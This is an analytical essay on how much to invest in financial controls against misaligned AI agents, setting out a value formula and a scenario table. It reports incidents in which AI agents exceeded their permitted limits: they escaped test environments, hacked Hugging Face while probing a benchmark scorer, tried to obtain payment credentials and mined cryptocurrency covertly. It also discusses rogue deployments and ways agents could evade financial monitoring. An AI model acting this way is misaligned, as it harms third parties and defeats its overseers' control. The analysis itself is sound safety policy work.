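# Deciding how much to invest in financial defenses against misaligned AI

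## What financial defenses are and why their value depends on the scenario

Financial defenses against misaligned AI are controls on money that could slow or stop an AI system pursuing goals its developers and users did not intend. Most of these controls already exist for other reasons. Anti-money-laundering (AML) laws require banks, card companies and many cryptocurrency businesses to identify their customers, monitor transactions and report suspicious activity to the authorities, and sanctions laws require them to freeze or refuse certain payments. A few proposed controls would apply only to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks without a person approving each step.

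Money is worth examining because it buys almost everything else. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that an AI system with nearly any final goal would have reason to seek resources such as money. They add that access to cryptocurrency would help an AI system replicate itself, because it could buy the computing power a copy needs. They also point out that ordinary currency mostly moves through banks, so banks and the governments that regulate them can monitor or halt transfers. Such controls are a plausible defense, but it is harder to say whether they are worth the investment.

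A bank has a limited compliance budget, a regulator can impose only so many duties before firms and voters object, and a funder could pay for other AI safety work instead. Each must decide whether to use these limited resources on financial controls, which help against a misaligned AI only if it needs money and must get or spend it where someone can intervene. Either condition can fail. Marino and Juels mention researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba who found that an agent they were developing had opened covert network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. The agent did not have to pass a customer check to mine the coins.

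A rough formula keeps the parts of the decision separate:

V = Σ (p × m × e × L) + B − C

V is the net value of a control, and the sum runs over scenarios. For each scenario, p is its probability and L is the harm at stake. Within that scenario, m is the chance that money is the binding constraint (the resource whose shortage limits what the AI can do) and passes a point where someone can intervene, and e is the fraction of the harm that the control then averts. B is the control's benefit against human criminals, and C is its cost. With invented figures of 10 percent for p, 50 percent for m and 20 percent for e, the control averts 1 percent of L. Halving any one of these figures would halve that result, so an argument about how well banks catch fake identities does little to narrow the estimate while m remains a guess. B can be large for a shared control, which works against human criminals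 as well as AI, and is close to zero for an AI-specific one.

### How a payment passes through the checks

United States rules give a well-documented example. Under FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a chapter of the manual that US bank examiners share, a bank must collect a name, a date of birth, an address and an identification number before it opens a personal account. These know-your-customer (KYC) checks require only a reasonable belief that the bank knows who the customer is. The bank need not confirm every item, and it may finish verifying after the account is open. A passport or driver's license is often enough, and a comparison with credit-bureau records may be too. For a company, the bank can check documents showing that the company legally exists. FFIEC's *Customer Due Diligence* (2018) adds a duty to work out what the relationship is for, build a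 risk profile from that, and keep monitoring for suspicious transactions.

If the customer now pays a shop by card, the shop's bank sends a request across the card network to the bank that issued the card, which approves or declines it within seconds. If the issuer declines, the purchase doesn't go through. The sending bank can block an ordinary bank transfer in much the same way.

Most AML work happens later. Software or an employee flags something unusual, staff review the alerts, someone decides whether to report, and the bank files a suspicious activity report and keeps monitoring the account. The manual's chapter on reporting, also titled FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, describes these stages. OCC's *Suspicious Activity Reports (SAR)*, from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gives a bank 30 calendar days to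 file after first detecting the facts, and up to 60 if it has no suspect. By then the payment has usually gone through. The reports are for investigators, so FDIC's *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025) stresses keeping records good enough to reconstruct what happened in an account. The best-known threshold, which triggers an automatic report on transactions above $10,000, applies to cash.

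Sanctions screening can act sooner. The bank compares the parties to a payment with lists that the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) maintains. FFIEC's *Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2007) describes the targets as foreign countries and regimes, terrorists, drug traffickers, weapons proliferators and the like. If a listed party has an interest in the money, the bank blocks it and holds it in a separate interest-bearing account until the target comes off the list, the sanctions program ends or OFAC licenses a release. If the deal breaks sanctions but no listed party has a claim on the funds, the bank rejects the payment instead. The same document illustrates the difference with trade between two companies under the old Sudan sanctions. Screening depends on somebody having named the target in advance, and an AI system that nobody has identified won't be on any list.

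Stablecoins change who can see what. A stablecoin is a token that aims to hold the value of an ordinary currency, nearly always the dollar. It is recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the global anti-money-laundering standard, put the total in circulation at $316 billion in October 2025 in its *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026). In the primary market, the issuing company takes in dollars and creates tokens, mostly for exchanges and institutions, whose identities it checks. Everyone else trades in the secondary market, where the issuer takes part only through the program that records transfers.

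That program still gives the issuer a lot of power. *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), a proposed rule from OFAC and FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, explains that an issuer may be able to bar a particular address from moving its tokens, and that some issuers can destroy tokens and reissue the same value to a victim of crime. An issuer can therefore freeze the funds of someone it has never identified.

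US rules on what issuers must do with this power are partly unsettled. The law firm Sidley reads the proposal as requiring issuers to be able to block and freeze secondary-market transfers, but not to monitor them or file suspicious activity reports on them. The proposal lets issuers choose the technical means (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). A separate proposal in June limited KYC to the issuer's direct customers, and the agencies preliminarily rejected a duty to check every holder as unfeasible, according to Sanneh's *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (2026). Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026) reports that the OCC issued a final stablecoin rule on October 21, 2026, effective January 18, 2027, while the AML, sanctions and customer-identification rules were still proposals.

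A self-hosted wallet is a cryptocurrency wallet that the key holder controls directly, with no company in between. A user can open one without applying to anyone, because software generates a secret key and derives an address from it. Whoever holds the key can spend the funds at that address. Because FATF's standards place duties on intermediaries, transfers between two such wallets fall largely outside AML controls, with sanctions as the main exception.

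The holder usually faces another KYC check at an off-ramp, a business that exchanges cryptocurrency for ordinary bank money. Off-ramps are useful to investigators as long as sellers insist on bank money. FATF has seen buyers of prohibited goods pay in stablecoins without ever cashing out through an intermediary, though it acknowledges that there is little data on how often this happens.

Marino and Juels write that bank-style controls are unworkable on a blockchain by design. That applies more to Bitcoin than to the large stablecoins. FATF counted 90 percent of stablecoins as centrally run in mid-2025, and Marino and Juels acknowledge that issuers can freeze tokens, though they doubt that freezing them achieves much.

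### One purchase, three buyers

Public debate about AI agents and money tends to conflate three cases: a delegated agent that exceeds its authority, an agent run by a criminal, and an ownerless agent that runs and spends with no person or firm in control. Marino and Juels sort harms by cause, into error, misuse, misalignment and rogue AI. A bank would find it more useful to ask who is behind the account, because its checks record that. The same purchase, $500 of computing power rented from a cloud company, looks quite different in each of those three cases.

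Suppose a design studio lets an AI agent pay software bills with the company card. The studio has stated the agent's goal too loosely, and the agent rents $500 of computing power that nobody asked for. The bank treats the studio as its customer. Under the FFIEC manual, when an agent opens an account on behalf of another person, that person is the customer. The manual does not cover AI agents, but KPMG's *Your money, their agent* observes that US rules contain no exception for AI, so the existing duties apply. The studio correctly passes every check because it exists, is on no sanctions list and rents servers every month. The problem is resolved when somebody at the studio reads the statement, disputes the charge and cancels the card.

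How soon that happens depends on how much the studio has handed over. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the security of agent payments, distinguish four levels of autonomy:

- At Level 0 the agent only advises.
- At Level 1 it executes pre-approved kinds of transaction, and people approve the exceptions.
- At Level 2 it acts within a policy and people review periodically.
- At Level 3 people set only high-level goals and constraints.

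A studio at Level 2 might find the charge at the end of the month, but if the payment was made on a blockchain, finding it may not help. Marino and Juels cite an agent called Lobstar Wilde that mistakenly sent someone cryptocurrency tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip. This was an error rather than misalignment, but there was no bank to reverse the transfer.

When a fraudster runs the agent, the bank sees whatever name is on the account, which may be the fraudster's own, a front company's or a stolen identity. AML law exists for this situation. One payment of $500 is unlikely to stand out, so monitoring has to find a pattern across many payments. A report that arrives weeks later is still useful because there is a person to trace and prosecute. How often this works has to be judged from the record against human criminals. This case can overlap with the delegated one, because an attacker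 who hijacks an honest owner's agent leaves records that point to the victim. Marino and Juels describe such an attack on an agent called AIxbt, which sent the attacker $100,000 in cryptocurrency.

When an agent has no owner, what the bank sees depends on the route the money takes. If the agent has escaped the studio's control but still uses its card, the bank sees the studio, which can still cancel the card. If a person fronts for the agent, knowingly or not, the bank sees that person. If the agent pays from a self-hosted wallet to a cloud company that accepts stablecoins, no bank has the buyer as a customer, and the issuer sees only an address. The first firm with AML duties to handle the money may be the exchange where the cloud company converts the stablecoins, and the exchange's customer is the cloud company, not the agent. FinCEN and OFAC give a nearly identical transaction, a payment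 from a self-hosted wallet to a vendor, as an example of secondary-market activity. The issuer may well be able to freeze the address, but under the proposed rule it would have no duty to look for such payments, so a tip would probably have to come from the cloud company, an investigator, or a developer who has lost track of a system.

When an account is for something that is not a legal person, KYC rules treat the individual who opens it as the customer. The manual's example is a civic club. Applying the rule to software is an inference, but it would mean that an AI's account belongs to whoever opened it, and that an AI agent with no owner has no one who could honestly sign for an account.

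Evidence about one of these cases transfers poorly to the others. The studio's spending cap will restrain its own agent but won't limit spending from a wallet the studio doesn't know about. Successfully prosecuting a fraudster provides little evidence about an opponent that no court can jail.

### Takeoff and levels of capability

The checks also need time to work, and the time available depends on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts weeks or months, and a slow one lasts years. In a takeoff of eight weeks (56 days), a bank that detected a suspicious payment on the first day and had no suspect could lawfully file its report after the takeoff was over. Over several years, the same report could lead to an investigation, a freeze or a change in the law, though rulemaking is slow even on that timescale. The GENIUS Act, the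 US stablecoin law behind the proposals described above, passed in July 2025, and its AML rules were still not final more than fifteen months later.

Three rough levels of capability are enough for the decision. No test score marks the boundaries between them.

- **Below human level:** the system completes many tasks but often fails at long ones, and it depends on accounts and machines that people provide.
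- **Roughly human level:** the system can do the remote work of a competent professional, which includes earning an income and dealing with a bank or supplier over weeks.
- **Far beyond human level:** the system outperforms the best human teams in most fields, and may find ways of getting resources that nobody planned for.

Mao and colleagues grade autonomy, which is separate from capability. Lobstar Wilde, for example, had the autonomy to send $450,000 but could not reliably send $100. The distinction affects the formula because L probably grows with capability while e probably shrinks. If so, a control could work best against the systems that can do the least damage.

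### The order of the estimates

The estimates build on one another, so the order matters.

1. List the scenarios and find those in which money is the binding constraint. This gives p, L and a first value for m.
2. Set out the possible controls and what each can see or stop. Money that never passes such a point drops out, which lowers m.
3. Measure what existing controls achieve against human criminals. The result supplies B, and a starting point for e.
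4. Adjust that starting point for the ways in which an AI differs from a human criminal. This gives e, most likely as a wide range.
5. Count the costs to banks, to their customers and to people with legitimate uses for AI agents. The total is C.
6. Combine the terms into V for each control, together with its regret: how much worse the choice turns out than the best available one if a different scenario arrives.
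7. Fix the timing, which means a date or a warning sign for each control, since some take years to build and others can wait.

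## List the scenarios and find where money is the binding constraint

An AI that rents its computers needs money every month, but one running on its developer's machines may never need any. Four questions distinguish the scenarios: how capable the AI is, how fast takeoff is, whether the AI operates inside or outside its developer's systems, and whether it still needs people and suppliers. The answers give 24 combinations, but many call for the same defenses, and a few make little sense, such as a below-human system that needs no suppliers. A table with eight rows is therefore enough to decide on financial controls.

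| Capability and location | Takeoff | Needs people and suppliers? | What it must buy | From whom | Regulated firm in between? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below human level, inside | Not yet begun | Yes | Almost nothing | The developer supplies the computing | No |
| Below human level, outside | Not yet begun | Yes | Use of a model, a server | AI companies, cloud companies | Usually |
| Roughly human level, inside | Fast or slow | Yes | Little, unless it wants a foothold outside | The developer supplies the computing | Only for outside purchases |
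| Roughly human level, outside | Slow | Yes | Computing every day, online services, human labor | Cloud companies, chip sellers, contractors | Usually, though some sellers take cryptocurrency directly |
| Roughly human level, outside | Fast | Yes | The same, sooner and in larger amounts | The same sellers | Usually, but most reports arrive too late |
| Far beyond human level, inside | Fast | Yes, through the developer | Little of its own | The developer's suppliers | Yes, but the payments are the developer's normal business |
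| Far beyond human level, outside | Slow | Yes | Chips, electricity, buildings, labor | Manufacturers, utilities, landlords, workers | Usually, because the sums are large |
| Far beyond human level, outside | Fast or slow | No | Nothing | Nobody | No |

An AI can move from one scenario to another. For example, one that copies itself out of its developer's data centers loses its free computing and has to rent. The speed of takeoff affects how long people have to notice more than it affects what the AI must buy.

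The row for below-human systems outside covers two kinds of agent. Some agents consist of a few small files of instructions and memory, and they send every request to a model that an AI company hosts. Copying the files costs almost nothing, but each copy must pay the company for every step it takes, and the company can close the account. Other agents run a model whose developer has published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so they need only a machine to run it on.

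### Splitting the old m into m and c

In the opening formula, m combined two conditions that need separate estimates. From here on, m is only the chance that money is the binding constraint in a scenario. The share of the needed money that passes through a controllable point is c. A controllable point is any firm that can identify the payer, refuse the payment or freeze the funds. In the formula, m × c replaces the original m.

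To estimate m, we can imagine that the AI's income falls to zero and ask whether it would achieve much less after trying the alternatives. If an AI can't pay for something but finds a free substitute an hour later, money wasn't its binding constraint. It may have needed login credentials, skill, time or somebody's trust much more.

A dollar counts once toward c if it crosses a controllable point anywhere on its way in or out, so income that arrives through a bank counts even if the AI later spends it from a self-hosted wallet. A high c doesn't mean that the firm at that point would notice anything wrong, because e, the fraction of the harm that the control averts, accounts for that.

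### The dispute over whether money matters

Money is most likely to be the binding constraint for a roughly human-level AI outside a laboratory, because running a large model is expensive. Suppose that its weights take up 5 terabytes. A standard server has eight Nvidia H100 chips with 640 gigabytes of memory between them, so one running copy needs eight servers, or 64 chips. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, that copy costs about $4,600 a day, or $1.7 million a year. A small software company can earn that much, but the AI would have to build up that income from nothing, sustain it, and increase it for each additional copy.

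An AI could steal computing power instead of paying for it, but the owner may notice the bill and lock the account, and the AI would then have to steal more. Contractors and landlords also want regular payment. RepliBench, a UK government test suite for the skills an AI would need to replicate, covers getting both money and computing power.

People disagree about how much of this spending anyone could stop. One side accepts that online crime is hard to prevent, but argues that the proceeds still have to buy computing and that an operation large enough to be dangerous is also large enough to notice. The other side replies that plenty of small sellers rent out powerful machines and ask few questions, and that many chips are already privately owned and untracked. Both sides rely on what seems plausible. If the sellers ask few questions, tighter rules for banks will do little by themselves, because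 the bank's customer is the seller, not the renter.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, has studied agents that replicate and acquire resources without human control. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a machine-written summary of that study, such agents could earn significant revenue in existing scam markets, and the authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down clusters that stayed hidden. METR nonetheless gave a specific evaluation threshold for this threat a lower priority than tests of general autonomy and adaptation. If METR is right about shutdown, the realistic aim would be to slow the agents' growth, which a shortage of money would do. However, the same summary mentions illegitimate ways to get computing power, which are a reason to keep m well below 1.

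Money seems to matter little to an AI that takes its developer's computing power, because the developer has already bought the chips and pays for the electricity. The AI has to get past the company's internal monitoring, but it makes no payment that a bank could examine. It can still run out of budget. Discussing METR's recent work, Wiblin describes an agent that was told to use another model through a particular account and found that the account had no computing credits left. But whoever runs the account sets that limit, and no bank is involved.

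For an AI far beyond human level, payment may be one option among many. Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* argues that an AI with human-level learning abilities could copy itself onto every computer it had access to and pool what the copies learned. It adds that such systems might discover serious security weaknesses and manipulate people through language alone. An AI could use any of these abilities to get things it would otherwise have to buy.

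The best reply is that the owners of chips, power stations and buildings will usually want payment. But a person whom the AI has persuaded could pay them from their own account, and although the money would pass through a bank, it would look like an ordinary customer's payment. Bengio was writing about systems that did not exist, so his argument supports a low m in these rows but not a specific value.

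Financial controls would do little against an AI that earns its money lawfully. Suppose a roughly human-level AI writes software for clients through a company that a person has registered. The clients pay for real work, and the company pays its taxes and its cloud bill. AML monitoring looks for signs of crime, so it would find nothing here. The AI might be unable to keep operating without the income, and every dollar might pass through a bank, so m and c could both be close to 1. But e is close to zero, so the controls would still avert almost nothing. A KYC check could find a problem only if someone had lied about who owns or runs the company.

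### What the agents did in real incidents

We can roughly check these arguments against several recent incidents by asking, for each one, whether the agents needed money, whether they sought it and whether they used it.

The largest case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, in an environment it believed was isolated. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the internet starting July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI's public statement, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calls the models' actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, so the case fits the subject even though nobody had lost track of who owned the agents.

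*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they were looking for a way to cheat. The attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the benchmark's automated scorer worked.

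The agents needed access, and they didn't pay for it. They used login credentials that other people had left exposed on the internet, a stranger's storage account, and a machine that a customer of another cloud company was using. They didn't pay their own running costs either, because OpenAI was running the test. Such costs can be considerable. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their own investigation used about $400,000 in credits for AI models. The investigators concentrated on July 7 to 13 and say that their data missed a small fraction of the activity, so they could have missed an attempt to buy something.

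Financial controls had little chance of working here. OpenAI says the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrative access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. The alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came from a cybersecurity monitoring tool on July 19.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. The test instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In two of the incidents the models relied on basic hacking techniques, and Anthropic mentions no attempt to pay for anything.

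In the remaining incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 did look for money. It was trying to publish a malicious software package, which required an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. It could not find a free number, so it tried several ways to get money for one. Anthropic's later assessment adds that the model tried to use credentials for online payment processors and searched for cryptocurrency. These attempts all failed. The model then found a free service that made the phone number unnecessary, and the package ran on 15 real systems.

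This is the most informative real case for estimating m. Nobody had told the model to seek funds, so the case gives at least one concrete example of the general argument that agents will want money for almost any goal. But the shortage only delayed the model. Anthropic's July post also does not credit any bank or payment company with the failure, so the case is poor evidence that financial controls work.

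Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In its later assessment, it attributes them partly to biased reasoning, in which a model discounted evidence that it was on the real internet, and to reckless pursuit of the task. It also reports a fourth incident, from January 2026. It found no sign in any of the incidents that a model was pursuing goals beyond its assigned exercise.

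The developers' own paper on Alibaba's agent, ROME, differs slightly from the summary by Marino and Juels. *Let It Flow* (December 2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. According to the paper, an agent opened a covert connection to an outside computer, and the developers also observed that chips they had set aside for training were being used to mine cryptocurrency. The paper lists these separately and does not present the connection as a means to the mining. Neither was requested in the prompts or required by the tasks.

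ROME had no evident need for money. Mining can produce money, so the agent was acquiring some in a loose sense, but the paper mentions no wallet or spending. ROME's developers call the behavior a side effect of training by trial and error, which is different from saving money to buy something. If coins had reached a wallet, the first regulated firm to see them would probably have been the exchange where someone later sold them.

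In all of these incidents somebody else paid for the computing, and the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. They resemble the inside rows of the table, even where the agents reached outside systems. An AI that had to pay rent for a year would be under a pressure that none of these agents faced, so the incidents are decent evidence for a low m inside a laboratory but weak evidence about m outside one.

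METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the inside rows more systematically. It assessed whether AI agents in use within Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but could not have made them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) specifies that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority company effort to shut it down.

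METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It also reported that, outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. The companies could withdraw from the exercise without METR disclosing it and could redact private information, though METR stands by its conclusions.

A small rogue deployment inside a company doesn't pay for anything, but the company can find it and switch it off. That would give it a reason to leave, and once outside it would need to pay for computing power or keep stealing it. Money could therefore matter when it leaves, even if it didn't before.

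### Two rows worked through

In a slow takeoff, a roughly human-level AI outside a laboratory is a useful contrast to the same AI inside one. The figures that follow are invented and only illustrate the method.

Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the AI outside relies mainly on computing it pays for and, if it does, a two-thirds chance that losing its income would hold it back even after it tried the alternatives. Then m is 0.4. Mythos 5 is a reason not to put the two-thirds much higher, since that model found a free alternative soon after its attempts to get money failed.

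Suppose that, of a typical $100 the AI spends, $60 goes to large cloud companies by card or bank transfer, $15 goes to contractors through banks and payment apps, and $25 goes in bitcoin from a self-hosted wallet to sellers who keep it. The first $75 crosses a controllable point. If the AI also received the bitcoin without going through any regulated firm, c is 0.75 and m × c is 0.30. If the last $25 had instead moved in a stablecoin whose issuer can freeze it, c would be 1, although the issuer would still need some reason to look at the payment.

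Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the AI inside the company needs to buy something from outside to carry out its plans, and that 80 percent of the money it would spend would cross a controllable point. Then m × c is 0.04, less than a seventh of the figure for the AI outside.

| | m | c | m × c | Range of m | Range of c | Range of m × c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside, slow takeoff | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.08 to 0.63 |
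| Inside | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.005 to 0.09 |

The ranges are wide but barely overlap, so anyone who accepts them can be fairly confident that financial controls reach more of the outside scenario than of the inside one, even if unsure of either number.

### Forecasts of timing and two common errors

Each row also needs a probability, p, which depends partly on when capable systems arrive. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that its timelines had become slightly shorter. It forecasts milestones such as the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

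The group's original model relied on METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks an AI can complete. AI Futures Project explains that the August version also draws on revenue and on uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the work. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had said that a clearly faster-than-exponential trend in METR's measurements would make the forecast much shorter.

Timing forecasts are hard to compare because forecasters choose different milestones. *Landmark new METR report*, from 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that covers AI risk, discusses what it would mean for automated AI research to arrive in 2028, which is a different milestone from the Automated Coder.

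An AI might be able to rent servers and deal with a bank well before it reached either of the two milestones, so the scenarios in the outside rows at roughly human level could happen before the date forecast for either milestone. Knowing either date also wouldn't be enough to determine how fast takeoff would be.

Forecasters who disagree about timing will value a control differently. If one gives the outside row a 30 percent chance during the years the control would operate and another gives it 5 percent, their estimates of the harm averted in that row will differ sixfold. They could therefore reach opposite decisions even if they agree completely about banks.

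A common error is to judge the controls by one favorite scenario. If only the two worked rows were possible, with a 30 percent chance that the AI is outside and a 70 percent chance that it is inside, the average m × c would be about 0.12. Considering only the outside case gives 0.30, about two and a half times that average, and considering only the inside case gives 0.04, about a third of it.

The size of the harm also matters. If the inside scenario would do ten times as much damage, about three-quarters of the harm that financial controls could reach (p × L × m × c) is in the inside row, even though its m is tiny.

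The other error is to treat scenario probabilities as measurements. Researchers can measure related rates. For example, Anthropic built a simulated hacking test with no permitted solution and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. But these rates come from one artificial test, and Anthropic is cautious about what they imply. They can't be used as p, the chance that a misaligned AI ends up in a particular row of the table.

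It is safer to give each guess a range and check whether the conclusion holds across it. In the example, the finding that three-quarters of the reachable harm lies inside the laboratory assumes an m of 5 percent for that row, a figure nobody has measured. The share falls to 38 percent if m is 1 percent and rises to 86 percent if m is 10 percent.

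## Set out the possible controls and what each can see or stop

The share of an AI's money that crosses a controllable point, c, depends on which firms along the route can act and what they can see. Nine of the ten controls compared here apply in roughly this order: checks when someone opens an account, registration and limits for agents, monitoring and blocking while the account is in use, freezes and exchange checks for cryptocurrency, and customer checks by whoever sells the computing power. The tenth, an emergency power to cut agents off, could apply at any stage. Several of these controls exist only as proposals, so estimates of how long they would take to build are rough.

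### Denton's case for finance as a control point

Peter Denton, who works in payments operations at the Bank of England, argues in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* that payment systems are an unusually good place to control AI agents. He published the piece as a personal view on the Bank's staff blog, Bank Underground, in September 2025.

His reasons resemble the usual case for regulating AI chips. Payments are easy to count, and much of the world's money moves through a few large banks, card networks and messaging systems. Those firms can see transactions and refuse them. Denton draws on the political economists Farrell and Newman, who describe how authority over such firms lets a government watch a network and cut people off from it. AML and sanctions rules already work this way. He adds that enforcement doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it causes enough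 friction.

Denton would create two tiers, in which people keep their present freedom over their money and agents get a fenced-off kind of access. He suggests five tools:

- mandatory registration of wallets that agents control
- tighter management of APIs, the connections through which one company's software sends requests to another's
- limits on what an agent's wallet can pay for, or on how much it can spend
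- flagging unusual payments by agents and passing them to someone for review
- powers, prepared in advance, to deny agents service in high-risk situations

Part of the attraction is that governments could relax or reverse these controls if fears about agents turn out to be overstated. Denton leaves open who would be in charge. He suggests that a central bank could hold the emergency powers that affect financial stability and that consumer regulators could keep the register, but he also considers giving both jobs to a new authority.

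He overstates the case when he writes that AI systems without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale, at least in today's economy. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently bought nothing. The claim is more plausible for an AI that has to rent computers month after month.

"Detectable" can also mean either that a payment is visible or that an AI agent can be identified as its source. A card network can detect every payment that crosses it, but it may not be able to tell whether a person or a program entered the card number. Denton's argument about concentration shows that payments are visible. His tools mostly depend on identifying agents, since a cap on agents' spending doesn't limit an agent that the bank takes for a person.

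### Checks when an account opens

Banks, payment companies and exchanges could strengthen the identity checks they already run by comparing documents with government records, asking the applicant to appear live on camera, or repeating the check when an account's use changes sharply. They would then have better evidence that a real person with that name is applying.

Identity checks are an obstacle for software acting alone. Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that an agent cannot become a counterparty in traditional finance unless someone takes it through account opening, AML screening and an agreement on who is liable. But the checks won't reveal an AI acting through a willing person, or one using an account that its owner opened years ago. A bank could add a better verification service within months, while a national digital identity scheme would take years. A firm can easily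 drop a check, although it may still hold the documents it has collected.

Some lenders now use AI agents to check applicants. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe a system at a consumer credit business that cut the process from several days to a single day for about four in five cases. They warn that manipulated information from an applicant could still alter the outcome despite their safeguards, so automating the checks may also add a new weakness to them. The three are consultants writing about their own deployment, so the time savings need independent confirmation, but their warning is more credible because it goes against their interest.

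Verified company ownership is meant to stop people from hiding behind a business. Since 2018, US banks have had to identify the individuals who own at least 25 percent of a company customer, plus one person who controls it, but they can largely rely on what the customer tells them. A government register of verified owners would let banks check those answers. Britain passed a law for this in October 2023 and began requiring new directors and controlling owners to verify their identities in November 2025, so two years is a reasonable minimum for building such a register. A government can also easily undo this control, as the United States did in March 2025, when FinCEN exempted companies formed in the country from reporting their owners to a federal register.

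A good register lets a bank see a named human behind every company, but not who makes the decisions. In the earlier example of an AI that writes software for clients through a registered company, the ownership record could be accurate without showing that the AI makes the decisions.

### "Know Your Agent" and its weak point

"Know Your Agent" is the proposed equivalent of know-your-customer (KYC) checks for software agents. A registry would connect each agent, and perhaps each wallet it controls, with an owner and a mandate stating what the agent may do. A regulator or an industry body could run it. Gong also discusses blockchain registries, such as those built to the ERC-8004 standard, which no single company has to run.

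Most of these controls are still being planned. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank, plans a Know Your Agent protocol, according to *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?*, an opinion piece in The Business Times. For now, its managing director has urged people not to give agents their account details. FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute and ABA Recommend AI Agent Security Guides* reports that the two US bank trade groups have asked for voluntary technical guides to help banks identify which automated system is acting and what it is allowed to do. A voluntary standard might take a year or two, and a legal duty enforced by several countries would take longer. Either would be simple to withdraw unless sellers had come to rely on it.

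The obvious weakness of registration is that it binds only agents whose owners comply. On this view, the registry would mostly contain the agents that worry people least. Of the three buyers of $500 of computing power, the design studio registers its agent, so the bank can compare the purchase with the mandate and refuse it. The fraudster doesn't register, or registers through a front company. The ownerless agent has nobody to register it.

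Supporters of registration can reply that an agent can be misaligned even when its owner is honest. If a flaw were discovered in a model that ran a million registered agents, banks could use the registry to identify which accounts to restrict that day. Registration is therefore more useful against delegated agents than the simple objection suggests.

The other reply is that banks and sellers could refuse to deal with unregistered agents, which would make being unregistered suspicious. This works for cars because anyone can see when a number plate is missing, but a bank would need to be able to recognize an agent that hasn't declared itself. An agent using a customer's password may look just like the customer.

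Wallets are harder still, because anyone can create another one in seconds, so a list of registered wallets gives little information about the others. An issuer could allow its stablecoin to move only between registered addresses, but then every human holder would have to register too. That would be close to the universal check that US agencies have preliminarily rejected.

### Spending caps and purpose limits

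A bank, card issuer or wallet provider can cap what an agent spends and restrict which kinds of seller it can pay. The owner can often do this without any new rule by giving the agent a separate card with a low limit, which takes minutes to set up or undo. A legal duty to cap all agents would probably take more than a year to introduce, and it would face the same difficulty as registration, because someone must first say that the account belongs to an agent.

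The firm that applies the cap sees the amount and the seller, but usually not what the purchase is for. For example, a payment to a cloud company could be for hosting a website or for running another copy of the agent.

A cap on each account also works only as well as the limit on how many accounts one owner can have. Running one copy of the large model in the earlier example costs about $138,000 over 30 days. With a cap of $1,000 a month, an AI would need about 138 accounts to pay for it. That would be a serious obstacle only where identity checks are good.

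Small errors can be stopped by requiring a person to approve each purchase. Denton mentions a *Washington Post* journalist whose agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him. An approval rule would have prevented that purchase, but no sensible monthly cap would have. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, has said the bank is working with AI providers on a similar control, under which a human authorizes any money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. The approval would have to come through a channel that the agent can't use.

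### Monitoring and blocking: the bank reports of October 2026

Both registration and caps therefore depend on whether banks can tell that an agent is acting. A series of reports in October 2026 gave the first substantial public evidence of whether they can.

In September, Meta launched Muse, an assistant that carries out tasks such as making bookings and purchases. The Business Times puts its downloads at more than 10 million. On October 22, Mills (2026) wrote in the Axios report *Scoop* that major US banks were detecting third-party AI agents inside customer accounts and that some seemed to be acting independently of their users' instructions. Her sources were mostly unnamed people at or near the banks.

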